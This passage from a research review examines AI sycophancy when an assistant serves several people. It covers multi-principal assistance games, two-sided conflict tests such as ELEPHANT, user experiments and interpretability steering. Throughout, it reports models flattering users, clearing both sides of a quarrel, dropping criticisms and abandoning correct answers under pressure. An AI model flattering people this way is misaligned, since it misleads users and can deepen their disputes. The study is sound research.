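The other assumption is the squaring, which makes one disappointment of 20 points count twice as much as two of 10 points combined. This gives the assistant good reason to compromise. If the penalties grew only in proportion to distance, the best answer with equal weights would be the middle number among the truth, Ruth's wish and Daniel's wish. The assistant would then tell the truth whenever the truth lay between the two wishes or matched one of them, including in the fourth row. But Ruth and her friend would pull the answer all the way to 10. Whether opposition leads to honesty or to compromise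 depends on how sharply people react to a very unwelcome answer, which we can't determine from the theory.

Requiring a definite verdict also removes the pull towards the middle. Suppose that Ruth's draft is far better and the assistant can answer only 10 or −10. With squared penalties and all weights at 1, the correct verdict has a total penalty of 400 and the wrong one 800. The authors' penalties add up to 400 either way, so the difference comes entirely from the penalty for departing from the truth. If the assistant may also call it a tie, it will do so, because a tie has a total penalty of 300. The correct verdict would have the lowest penalty of the three only if the weight on truth were more than 2.

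None of this affects praise that pleases one user without bothering another. Suppose Ruth and Daniel would each like 10 units of praise for drafts that deserve none, and neither minds what the other receives. The assistant then decides on each author's praise separately. If it weights pleasing and accuracy equally, it gives 5 units to an author who is alone with it and 5 to each when both are present, so adding the second user doubles the total flattery. Their wishes would start to cancel out only if Daniel resented hearing Ruth's draft praised, as he might if the praise seemed to imply that his own was worse.

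### Principals who misreport what they want

So far we have assumed that the assistant knows what each person wants to hear. If it has to rely on what they say, they may have reason to exaggerate. In the third row of the table, the truth is 0 and Ruth's and Daniel's wishes cancel. If Daniel honestly reports his wish as −10 but Ruth claims that she wants 40, the formula gives 10, which is exactly what she wants. Daniel can then exaggerate too, and the claims stop growing only at whatever limit the assistant sets.

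Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) study the general form of this problem in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. In an ordinary assistance game, a machine tries to serve one person and learns what that person wants by watching what they do. Both want the same result, so the person has an incentive to make their wishes clear. In a multi-principal assistance game, several people have different wishes, and the machine tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs. Each person cares only about their own payoff, so they may gain by misleading the machine.

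Fickinger and colleagues show that a theorem by Allan Gibbard, originally about voting, applies to these games. The theorem covers rules under which each person has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. When people's preferences can take any form, such a rule must limit the possible results to two, let a single person decide, or pick at random among rules of these two kinds. A machine that weighs everyone's wishes over three or more options will therefore sometimes reward people for acting strategically.

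The theorem doesn't apply to Ruth and Daniel if the only question is whose opening to use, because there are only two possible outcomes. Under a majority vote, for example, nobody gains by voting against their real preference. The problem returns if the assistant also considers how strongly each person feels, or if "merge the two" becomes a third option. When the options lie on a single scale and everyone prefers answers closer to their own ideal, picking the middle report avoids the problem, because nobody gains by exaggerating. Fickinger and colleagues set such cases aside, arguing that real preferences are often more complicated.

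In an earlier paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) simulated a machine that watched two people move around a small grid and inferred a single goal from their combined movements. When the two people's preferences largely overlapped, the second did best by behaving honestly. When the first person cared about something else entirely, the second did better with a misleading demonstration. Opposition between the principals therefore gave them a reason to be dishonest, whereas the claim relies on it to keep the assistant honest. The later paper proves that a computer can quickly work out the best misleading demonstration, so the difficulty of the calculation offers little protection.

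Fickinger and colleagues give the real-world example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and designed to learn from conversation. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues attribute this partly to how extreme the pranksters' messages were and partly to how many they sent. Tay illustrates how a determined group can dominate what a system learns when it learns from everyone, though the pranksters were amusing themselves and not competing for a favourable answer.

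As a remedy, Fickinger and colleagues propose learning from choices that have consequences for the people making them. They call a mechanism "collegial" when people earn enough of their payoff through their own actions. Someone who picks the wrong fruit to mislead a harvesting robot, for instance, ends up with that fruit. If these direct consequences matter enough, honesty is each person's best strategy under any rule. Smaller consequences also help. In a vote with three voters, three options and random tie-breaks, a third of the possible preference profiles give someone a reason to vote strategically, but only a ninth do when voters care as much about the direct consequences of their own choice as about the final result. The earlier paper adds a version with shared control, in which the machine decides at each step whether to act itself or let one of the people act, and learns from what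 they do.

These results apply most directly to questions about what to do, where people's wishes ought to count. They apply less directly to questions such as which of two drafts is better. An assistant that answered independently would give no weight to either author's hopes, so neither author would gain by exaggerating them. If overstating their wishes lets users change an assistant's verdicts, that is a sign of sycophancy.

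### Who supplies the rewards

Ruth and Daniel do not reward an assistant for its replies, so this theory can apply only to training. If developers collected approval from single users, each judging replies to their own prompts, adding a second person to a later conversation does not change how the assistant was rewarded.

Ratings from many people with opposing views would not be enough to stop training from rewarding flattery. Suppose a thousand people like Ruth and a thousand like Daniel rate private replies, and each prefers to hear that their own draft is better. Their preferences conflict, but each reply has to please only one person, so the assistant scores highest by agreeing with whoever is asking. The opposing preferences would cancel only if people who disagree rated the same reply.

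Even then, cancelling the reward for flattery would not remove the flattery the model already produces. If Daniel's rating cancels Ruth's, answers that agree and answers that correct score the same, and the formula from Shapira and colleagues implies that the model will keep agreeing as often as before. To make it agree less, the raters would also have to reward accuracy. This matters more if Yang and colleagues are right that most sycophancy is present before preference alignment begins, because training would then have to reduce a large amount of existing sycophancy as well as avoid adding to it.

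Shared ratings would give a developer some control that principals in the economic models lack. The developer would combine the ratings into one reward, much as Bernheim and Whinston's intermediary combines payments into one offer, and could choose the method. Adding up the ratings would favour the larger group and reward replies that praised everybody. Scoring each reply partly by whether it matched the model's independent answer would work against both effects, provided that answer was good.

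Raters who knew that their scores would shape the model would also have a reason to exaggerate them. Ruth might give the lowest possible mark to any reply that favored Daniel's draft, even if she thought the reply was fair. Limiting the range of marks would reduce the effect of her exaggeration but wouldn't make her honest. Following the collegial remedy, one could ask for ratings from people who have to live with the answer. If Ruth and Daniel must submit the article with the opening the assistant recommends, both have something to lose by rewarding a bad recommendation.

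## Two sides of a quarrel, each asking the assistant alone

Suppose that the night before a deadline, Daniel rewrote Ruth's half of their article without asking, and Ruth sent the publisher the old version without telling him. Each then opens a private chat, describes what the other did and asks who was in the wrong. The assistant is serving two people with opposed interests, but neither sees the other's answer. In the cheap-talk model, an adviser who values approval more than accuracy would flatter both of them in this situation. Many people take their quarrels to an assistant. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* cites a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from AI.

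### The same conflict from both sides

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *ELEPHANT* using posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was at fault. They took 1,591 posts whose writers the readers had judged not at fault, and had the language model GPT-4o retell each story from the viewpoint of the person who was at fault. The model being tested then read the two versions in separate prompts and had to answer each with only a verdict of at fault or not at fault.

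In one pair, a teenager refuses to help her mother, who has told her, "You know nothing." In the retold version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to say it. Gemini cleared the daughter and blamed the mother whichever one asked, while GPT-4o told each of them that she was not at fault.

On average, the 11 models cleared both sides in 48% of pairs. Tossing a coin for each version would clear both in 25%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest rate, at 15%, followed by GPT-5 at 22% and GPT-4o at 40%. A small Llama model had the highest, at 68%, but larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones.

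Cheng and colleagues also let the models reply freely. The replies validated both people in 60% of pairs and accepted both people's framing of the conflict in 76%. A model that does well on verdicts can still accept both framings. GPT-5 did so in 81% of pairs, so it often blamed one person without challenging that person's version of events.

Cheng and colleagues reached most of these models through an API, an interface that lets a program send requests to a model. Most people use an app or website instead, where the company adds its own instructions and other features. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave 1,000 of the pairs to four newer models by both routes. They collected the apps' verdicts in May 2026. The table shows how often each model cleared both sides:

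| Model | API (%) | Consumer app (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1 | 20.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1 | 38.3 |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4 | 44.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3 | 43.0 |

For three of the four models, tests through the API understate what ordinary users encounter. Random variation probably doesn't explain the difference, because Klem and Peters ran every app prompt three times and got the same classification each time for 91% of pairs. They could not tell which feature of the apps was responsible. They suggest that a Chinese emphasis on social harmony may explain DeepSeek's reversal, but the same company provides both the app and the API, so culture alone would not explain a difference between them.

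The bare verdicts need no interpretation. For the freely written replies, both teams used GPT-4o as the grader. Cheng and colleagues found that it agreed with human annotators at least 83% of the time. Klem and Peters found much weaker agreement. Among replies on which their two annotators agreed, the annotators judged that 30% accepted the user's framing, while GPT-4o judged that 52% did. The 76% figure for accepting both framings may therefore be too high.

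### Flattery or a one-sided story

If Ruth and Daniel each ask a model alone about their quarrel, it may side with each of them without being sycophantic. Each will give an account that makes them look reasonable, so even an impartial stranger might believe whichever account they heard. The model's verdict is sycophantic only if it differs from the one it would give on the same account with no sign that the person asking is part of the quarrel.

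Cheng and colleagues came close to measuring this when they tried rewriting the stories in the third person as a remedy. The rate of clearing both sides hardly changed, going from 40% to 35% for GPT-4o, from 68% to 64% for the small Llama model and from 67% to 68% for a larger one. The freely written replies changed much more. The share of pairs in which the model validated both people fell from 69% to 29% for GPT-4o and from 57% to 4% for the larger Llama model. For these three models, the verdict seems to depend mostly on how the story is told, while validation seems to depend mostly on whether the person telling the story is the one asking.

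Other evidence also suggests that the way a conflict is told affects the verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) altered 2,939 conflicts in 11 ways and had four models judge every version. About one verdict in eight changed, and the models treated the narration's point of view as morally relevant even though the conflict was the same. In one conflict examined closely, three of the four models initially found nobody at fault, a verdict that the two-way choice in *ELEPHANT* doesn't allow. In some of the pairs where a model cleared both sides, it may have judged that nobody was at fault. That judgement would be consistent, though lenient and already rejected by the forum's readers.

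An assistant's judgment still depends somewhat on who is asking. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared how seven models judged forum posts when evaluating them independently and when replying to the writer. When replying, every model switched from blaming the writer to clearing them significantly more often than the reverse. The replies also shifted towards non-committal positions, so models can equivocate even when only one person will read the answer.

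The 48% figure therefore mixes sycophancy with something closer to credulity. Either way, Ruth and Daniel each believe that the assistant took their side, but the remedies differ. An assistant that is merely credulous needs to hear Daniel's account as well as Ruth's, whether or not he ever reads the reply.

### How often assistants side with the person asking

The two-sided test in *ELEPHANT* covers only conflicts in which readers blamed one side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by largely the same team and published in *Science* in March 2026, compared models with human advisers on a wider range of questions. Its headline finding is that 11 models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". That sounds like a relative increase, but the figure only makes sense in percentage points:

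- On general advice questions, human advisers endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 39% of the time. The models' average was 48 points higher, or about 87%, which is more than twice the human rate. The Decoder, a technology news site, also gives the gaps in points, from 38 to 55 depending on the model.
- On 2,000 forum posts whose writers had been judged at fault, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The human rate is zero because the researchers selected the posts that way, so no relative increase can be calculated.
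- On 6,560 statements describing deceptive, illegal or otherwise harmful acts, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

The headline figure is presumably the average of 48, 51 and 47, which is about 49. For the advice questions and the harmful acts, the rates count only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action, so they exclude most replies from an assistant that usually hedges. On the advice questions, this left a median of 885 replies per model out of 3,027.

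Forum posts are also an unusual sample, because people write them to be judged. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) instead sampled a million real conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. A Claude model, used as an automatic grader, checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, kept its praise in proportion and spoke frankly.

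The grader found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but the rate was much higher for two subjects, relationships (25%) and spirituality (38%). Relationship questions were 12% of the total, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic conversations. In a common pattern, Claude agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, based only on the user's account. In another, Claude helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. These rates aren't comparable with those in *ELEPHANT*, which come from forced verdicts, and Anthropic warns that its grader may misclassify conversations.

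Anthropic suggests that Claude is more sycophantic in relationship conversations because users push back more and Claude hears only one side. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% elsewhere, and sycophancy was twice as common when users pushed back (18% against 9%). If pushback has the same effect whatever the subject, the extra pushback would account for only about half a percentage point of the 16-point gap between relationship conversations and the average. Hearing only one side may explain more of the gap, but Anthropic did not measure its effect separately.

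Anthropic then trained later models on invented relationship conversations built around the kinds of pushback that had produced sycophancy. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, in a test that had the model continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Much else changed between the two models, so the new training may not explain the whole drop. But the assistant was still answering one person at a time, so adding a second principal is not the only possible way to reduce sycophancy.

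### What agreement does to people in a dispute

The *Science* paper also reports three experiments, with 2,405 participants in the United States, on how a flattering answer affects someone in a quarrel. In two of them, participants imagined being someone in a dispute from the forum whom readers had judged to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's actions, then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. One of these experiments also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants thought it came from a person or an AI. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or critical. The sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do.

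Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how much they thought they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows the difference in ratings between those who got the sycophantic reply and those who got the critical one.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
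|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, source varied | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

In their messages to the other person, 75% of the participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Participants trusted the adviser more when they thought it was human, but neither the supposed source of the reply nor its tone changed its effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

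People also preferred the version that flattered them. In the imagined disputes with varied tone and in the live chats, they rated its replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, said they were 13% more likely to come back to it, and trusted its competence 6 to 8% more and its integrity 6 to 9% more. Flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, and participants often described sycophantic models as "fair" or "honest". Users who go to an assistant for an outside view are therefore particularly vulnerable to flattery.

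The live chats are the most realistic of the three experiments, and they show the smallest effects. They are also harder to interpret, because nobody had established who was to blame in the participants' own conflicts, so some participants who became more convinced they were right may have been correct. Every participant received either endorsement or criticism, so the experiments can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism.

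The researchers left out a neutral reply because they found that people often took neutral responses as implicit approval. Equivocation may therefore have some of the same effect as flattery. If the assistant tells Ruth and Daniel separately that the situation is complicated and both had their reasons, each may conclude that they did nothing wrong.

### The person who is not there

A friend of both Ruth and Daniel would have to consider what happens after giving advice. Cheng and colleagues argue that human confidants belong to a community and weigh loyalty to the person asking against the consequences for everyone else, which limits how far they validate one side. An assistant in a private chat has no such ties, and all its information about Daniel comes from Ruth.

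In an exploratory analysis, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* found that the flattering model's replies were significantly less likely than the critical model's to mention the other person or consider their perspective. The researchers suggest that this narrows users' attention to themselves and so makes them less inclined to put things right. The idea is plausible and agrees with earlier work on self-focused thinking, but the experiments did not test it. Defending the user requires less discussion of the other person, so the omission could simply be a feature of flattering replies and not the reason users are less inclined to make amends.

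When a model does discuss the absent person, it may claim to know more about them than it does. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) gave models ambiguous situations between people and found that they overwhelmingly settled on one coherent reading rather than leaving the situation ambiguous. Different models could be equally confident about incompatible readings. An assistant might tell Ruth that Daniel was trying to take over the article when she knows only that he rewrote it.

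Some users have noticed this. In *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, Liu and Ishfaq (2026) interviewed 17 young adults in the United States about using chatbots to cope with difficult emotions. One asked that a chatbot not make the other person "feel like a villain". Another pointed out that people give it only "a small snapshot" of what is going on.

### When the private verdict returns to the quarrel

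The other person may still encounter the assistant's opinion later. One man whom Liu and Ishfaq interviewed said he felt more confident in a confrontation once ChatGPT had agreed with him, and invited the other person to ask it too. If that person gave their own account of the conflict, ChatGPT might well side with them instead. In Klem and Peters's tests, the apps cleared both sides in 21 to 45% of conflicts. Two people who each consulted an assistant to settle the matter could then disagree more than before, each believing that a neutral party had backed them.

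Wang and Luppi (2026), in *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, collected 131 public accounts, videos and articles about AI in romantic relationships. In one, a man whose girlfriend kept asking ChatGPT for relationship advice said he felt "ambushed" by a robot's opinions during arguments. They also cite earlier research describing couples in which each partner consulted their own model, until one announced, "my AI says you've been a bad boyfriend". They compare this to a coalition, in which each partner recruits a third party against the other. A commenter quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* similarly worried that ChatGPT tells people that friends who advise them differently are the problem.

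These accounts show how a private answer can spread, but not how often it does. Wang and Luppi searched for phrases such as "boyfriend using AI to text me" and acknowledge that their sample probably over-represents secret and disputed use. Some cases also point the other way. The man who cited ChatGPT's agreement said that another time it had told him he was in the wrong, and he had apologised. About half of the people interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (2026) said that AI helped them manage their relationships, in some cases by showing them the other person's point of view during a conflict. In an essay that Wang and Luppi discuss, a woman uploaded the entire chat history of her relationship, so the model, unlike most assistants asked about a quarrel, had the other person's own words to work from. It told her that her boyfriend was the better communicator.

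A sceptical user can also imitate the *ELEPHANT* test. Some Reddit users in the study of sycophancy detection pretended to be a second person to see whether ChatGPT would change its answer. Ruth could open a new chat, write as Daniel and compare the two verdicts. She would have to describe his side fairly, which is difficult during a quarrel.

### What a second reader could add

Serving several principals does not limit an assistant's flattery when each principal gets a separate answer, because no single reply has to satisfy two people who disagree.

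If Ruth and Daniel asked together, the assistant would have both accounts, and both people would read its reply. The claim that a second principal reduces sycophancy depends on both people reading the reply, but having both accounts might explain much of any reduction. Cheng and colleagues found that merely telling GPT-4o to generate two opposite perspectives made it accept a user's framing less often. On posts where readers had blamed the writer, GPT-4o's rate fell from 34 percentage points above that of human advisers to 16 points above. On general advice questions, it fell from 34 points above the human rate to 9 points below. Neither test had a second reader, and the model had to make up the other perspective itself.

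An experiment could separate the two changes by giving the assistant both Ruth's and Daniel's accounts every time and varying only who will see the answer. If the verdict is the same whether Ruth reads it alone or with Daniel, then Daniel contributes only his account, and a written statement from him would work just as well. If the verdict moves towards the independent answer only when both will read it, then his presence itself reduces sycophancy.

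## Experiments that change whose opinion it is and who is addressed

In a one-to-one conversation, the person who holds the opinion usually also receives the reply, but in a shared conversation these can be different people. When Ruth and Daniel write to the same assistant, it can see Daniel's opinion while answering Ruth, and it may answer Daniel next. Researchers have separately varied who holds the opinion and who receives the reply, but always with a single user, so their results only suggest how an assistant might treat two.

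### "I believe" and "they believe"

Language models agree less often with a wrong opinion when it belongs to somebody other than the user. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Truth Is Overridden* on seven open models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters each. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 academic subjects, and put a wrong opinion before each question. After a bare "I believe the right answer is B", the models picked the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

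The researchers then varied who held the opinion and how much that person knew. In one version, the user claimed to be a beginner, an intermediate or an expert in the subject. In the other, the opinion belonged to a third person described in the same way, with "they believe" in place of "I believe". The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the wrong answer that the user or third person favoured.

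| Model | User, beginner | Third person, beginner | User, expert | Third person, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.0 | 23.5 | 39.5 | 34.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7 | 23.9 | 45.8 | 35.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.6 | 39.5 | 61.9 | 45.5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 51.3 | 45.8 | 58.5 | 47.9 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 77.9 | 51.4 | 77.8 | 60.6 |
| OPT 6.7B | 65.0 | 43.1 | 64.3 | 42.7 |
| Falcon 7B | 91.2 | 77.0 | 88.1 | 70.6 |

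Third-person wording lowered agreement in every model at every level of expertise. Wang and colleagues report an average drop of 13.6 percentage points, but the rates in their tables work out to drops of about 14 points for experts and 19 for beginners.

They also conclude that claimed expertise has almost no effect, because the models do not represent it. The rates for users mostly support this, since only Pythia agreed more with an expert user than with a beginner. But Qwen, Llama, Mistral and OLMoE followed a third-person expert 6 to 11 points more often than a third-person beginner, which does not fit the conclusion. A third person's credentials apparently had some effect on these four models, while the user's had none. We would expect this if the models' agreement with users had little to do with whether the user was likely to be right.

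Wang and colleagues also worked out which option a model would choose if it stopped at each of the successive layers that process its input. Without an opinion in the prompt, Llama came to prefer the correct answer in its later layers. When the prompt included the user's wrong opinion, that preference never formed, and the user's answer led from about layer 19 of 32. First-person and third-person prompts had similar effects until about layer 24. After that, first-person prompts ("I believe") moved the output probabilities much further from their no-opinion values than third-person prompts did.

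To test for cause and effect, the researchers copied the network's internal state from a run without an opinion into a run with one, which cut Llama's sycophancy by 36%. They copied it at the last layer, which replaced something close to the finished answer, so the result is weak evidence of where in the network the opinion begins to affect the answer. They did not copy states between runs that used "I" and runs that used "they".

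Newer models still defer somewhat more to the user than to a stranger, but they defer even more to a credible source. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 by taking questions that a model had answered correctly and adding one sentence in favour of a plausible wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the sentence attributed it to the user than to a friend or another unnamed person, and far more often when it credited an expert, a textbook or several independent sources. When a prompt contained two wrong answers, one from the user and one from a source such as a professor, models that changed their answer mostly followed the more trustworthy source.

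If Ruth mentions that Daniel prefers his own draft, his opinion should therefore count for less than hers, but it may count for more if she adds that he is a professor of the subject.

Shapira and colleagues argue that sycophancy about facts is mainly a failure to weigh evidence, in which a model gives a user's bare assertion too much weight. As evidence, they note that models that resist users also resist good sources. In a test where half the suggestions were wrong and half corrected a mistake by the model, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and 27% of those from a credible source. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus was less sycophantic, but it also rejected many useful corrections.

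One of their results fits this account poorly. They gave two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, sentences saying which answer the user wanted, such as "I'd be pleased if you said B". These sentences give no evidence about which answer is correct, yet they changed Llama's answer 57.7% of the time and Qwen's 73.6%, at least as often as ordinary statements of belief or doubt did.

### The same dispute labelled "mine" or "theirs"

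If two people each describe their quarrel to an assistant in private and it sides with both, it may be believing whatever it hears. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, ruled out this explanation by always giving the model both accounts. They wrote 60 disputes over matters such as an overhanging tree, a loan or how soon to wash the dishes. Each dispute had one paragraph from each party, based on the same facts. Only the labels "my side" and "their side" and the order of the paragraphs changed between prompts. The model had to answer "You" or "Them", so a model that judged only the content would side with the same person no matter who was asking.

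Neither of the two models tested, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1, did so consistently. Christian and Mazor measured a model's support for a party as the logarithm of the odds that it would side with them. Moving the "my side" label from one party to the other shifted this figure by an average of 16.1 for Qwen and 9.3 for GPT-4.1. In a dispute the model would otherwise consider evenly balanced, GPT-4.1's shift would move the odds from about 100 to 1 against a party to about 100 to 1 in their favour, and Qwen's from about 3,000 to 1 against to about 3,000 to 1 in favour. Qwen leaned towards the user in all 60 disputes, while GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of them.

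Giving these two models Daniel's account as well as Ruth's would not have been enough to make them impartial, because in a one-word verdict they still favoured whichever person said "my side". The experiment didn't test the case where Daniel also reads the reply.

Instructions to be fair worked badly. Qwen's shift stayed above 11 whether the prompt told it not to be sycophantic, to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if it didn't know. GPT-4.1 improved under two of these instructions but remained biased. When told not to be sycophantic, it overshot and favoured the other party by 5.9.

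Christian and Mazor had more success with a blinded copy of the model. They first let each model prompt a fresh copy of itself, which could judge the dispute without seeing who held which position. The models rarely did this unprompted, and when they did, they often left out information the copy needed. Christian and Mazor therefore ran the copy themselves, replacing the labels with "Person D" and "Person Q", and showed its verdict to the original model before it answered. Qwen followed the verdict in 85% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 79%. The remaining bias was much smaller than with any of the instructions.

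Some bias survived because the models followed the copy less often when it ruled against the user. GPT-4.1 followed it 76% of the time when it ruled against the user and 83% when it ruled in their favour. The paper reports a difference in the same direction for Qwen, 89% and 94%, but these figures are inconsistent with an overall rate of 85%. Christian and Mazor call the overrides of the copy's verdicts knowing, even intentional, sycophancy. That goes further than the evidence, because the original model could still see the "my side" label when it gave its final answer, so the bias that produced its unaided verdicts could also have produced the overrides.

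The copy's verdict is the independent answer, obtained during the conversation. An operator could pass it directly to Ruth and Daniel, which would prevent overrides and give both the same verdict whether they asked together or alone.

### Criticism that disappears from the reply

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* compared models' independent judgements of a post with their replies to its writer. Models answered freely, so the comparison could also measure how often they avoided a verdict, which a forced choice between "You" and "Them" does not allow. The independent judgement was the majority view across five differently worded prompts that presented the post as a stranger's. For the reply, the researchers sent the same post as a message from the user, with no further instruction. A grading model, checked against three human annotators, labelled the position each answer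 took.

On 200 posts about personal conflicts, the models often dropped a criticism they had made independently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 27.7% of the cases where it had judged the writer to be in the wrong, GPT-5 in 40.6% and Llama 3.3 70B in 46.3%. Claude never changed in the opposite direction, and the other two did so in about 4% of the relevant cases.

The researchers also used 400 posts from a forum for unpopular opinions. An answer could agree, partly agree, disagree or take no position. Models almost never went from disagreement to full agreement. Llama softened 46.8% of its disagreements to partial agreement. GPT-5 was more likely to switch to taking no position, which it did on 23.5% of the posts it had partly agreed with and 17.6% of those it had disagreed with.

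These figures probably overstate the effect of addressing the writer. The independent prompts included a request for a comment on the post, while the user's message contained only the post. A model might leave out its verdict simply because nobody had asked for one.

A second part of the study avoids this problem by changing only what the model was told about the user's mood. A line saying that the user had been lonely raised the rate of dropped criticism on the conflict posts by an average of 12.9 percentage points. Distress raised it by 10.3 points and joy by 7.8. On the opinion posts, bad moods mostly led to hedging. When GPT-4o was told that the user had been angry, the share of its disagreements that turned into no position rose by 63.2 points, although it had disagreed with fewer than 40 posts. Claude changed little when the system's instructions described the user's mood, but when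 users themselves said they were distressed, its rate of dropped criticism on the conflict posts rose by 16 points.

Models hedge even with one reader. To test whether Daniel's presence makes an assistant vaguer, a researcher would therefore have to compare its reply when he is present with its reply to Ruth alone, as well as with its independent answer. The users' mood could also matter, since two people who bring a quarrel to an assistant are likely to be upset.

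### Finding and changing the features for an addressee

Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) asked in *No Matter Who You Are* whether sycophancy depends on the model registering that it is speaking to someone at all. They looked for this signal inside two small models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, ideally one per concept.

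1. The researchers wrote pairs of inputs with the same content, only one of which carried a particular cue. They used three cues: the chat format from the model's own training, an instruction to respond to the user instead of continuing a text, and first-person instead of third-person wording.
2. For each cue, they picked the feature whose activity rose most when the cue was there and the feature whose activity rose most when it was absent.
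3. They removed each feature's direction from the network and asked the model to work out whom the next message in a four-person chat was for. Accuracy fell in most cases, which suggests that the features help the model recognise addressees.
4. They added one feature at a time to the model's activity while it took tests of sycophancy. Adding the first kind of feature strengthened the signal that someone was being addressed, and adding the second kind weakened it.

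The table shows the results for the features found by varying the instruction. The first three rows use moral disputes from *ELEPHANT* and give the model's rate minus the rate among human advisers, so 0.50 means the model validated the writer 50 percentage points more often than people did. The last row is the share of correct answers the model gave up when the user objected.

| Measure | Gemma, unchanged | Gemma, stronger | Gemma, weaker | Llama, unchanged | Llama, stronger | Llama, weaker |
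|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Indirectness | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Accepted framing | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Correct answers given up | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Across all features and tests, 58 of 60 comparisons for Gemma and 54 of 60 for Llama moved significantly in the expected direction. The rise to 0.81 may overstate the usual effect, because it came from the strongest push in the study, which also lowered Gemma's accuracy on MMLU from 71.5% to 66.6%. A much weaker push with the features for first-person and third-person wording moved validation to 0.62 or 0.39 and left accuracy unchanged.

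Adding random features had little effect on Gemma's validation score. In Llama, which was tested on a smaller sample, adding them gave average scores between 0.38 and 0.46. Part of Llama's fall from 0.50 to 0.25 may therefore come from disturbing the model at all.

The link between addressees and sycophancy seems to strengthen after pre-training. The pre-trained versions of both models could identify addressees about as well as the finished versions, but changing the features had almost no consistent effect on the pre-trained versions' sycophancy. The researchers also took a single feature from each pre-trained model and added it to both versions of that model. With the feature added, Gemma cleared the writer of blame in a dispute 0.5 points more often before the later training and 7.8 points more often after it. Llama's increases were 19.8 and 36.8 points, so part of the link already existed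 in Llama before the later training.

Sun and colleagues then tested whether sycophancy depends on who the addressee is. They took two pre-trained Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and trained them as assistants on conversations that replaced the usual "user" label with "John". If sycophancy were tied to a particular addressee, these models should have flattered John more than anyone else. They behaved almost the same with five other names from different cultures. The larger model scored 0.49 for validation both with John and on average with the others, and it abandoned 55% of its correct answers with John and 54% with the others. In the smaller model's later layers, the name John received less attention than unfamiliar names, but this did not change the model's behavior.

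The names appeared one at a time, with no information about the person's rank, expertise or wishes. The experiment therefore shows that deference carries over to a new name, but not what happens when two named people want different things. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 are small models from 2024, and current assistants may treat addressees differently.

### Does it matter who reads the answer?

The claim that a second principal curbs flattery assumes that the assistant's answer depends on who will read it. Shapira and colleagues tested this with the four newer models. In one condition, they told the model that its answer would go to the user, who might respond; in the other, they told it that only a private grader would see the answer. The user's wrong opinion swayed the models by a similar amount in both. The models had evidently understood the instructions, because they answered questions about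 them and used the information in a side task where the best choice depended on whether the user would see the reply.

This counts against the claim, at least on factual questions. If a model's answer to Ruth stays the same when she can't read it, there is little reason to expect it to change because Daniel can. But both conditions told the models that their score depended only on being correct, which removed any reason to seek approval. The test also hid the answer from its only user rather than adding a second reader who wanted the opposite answer.

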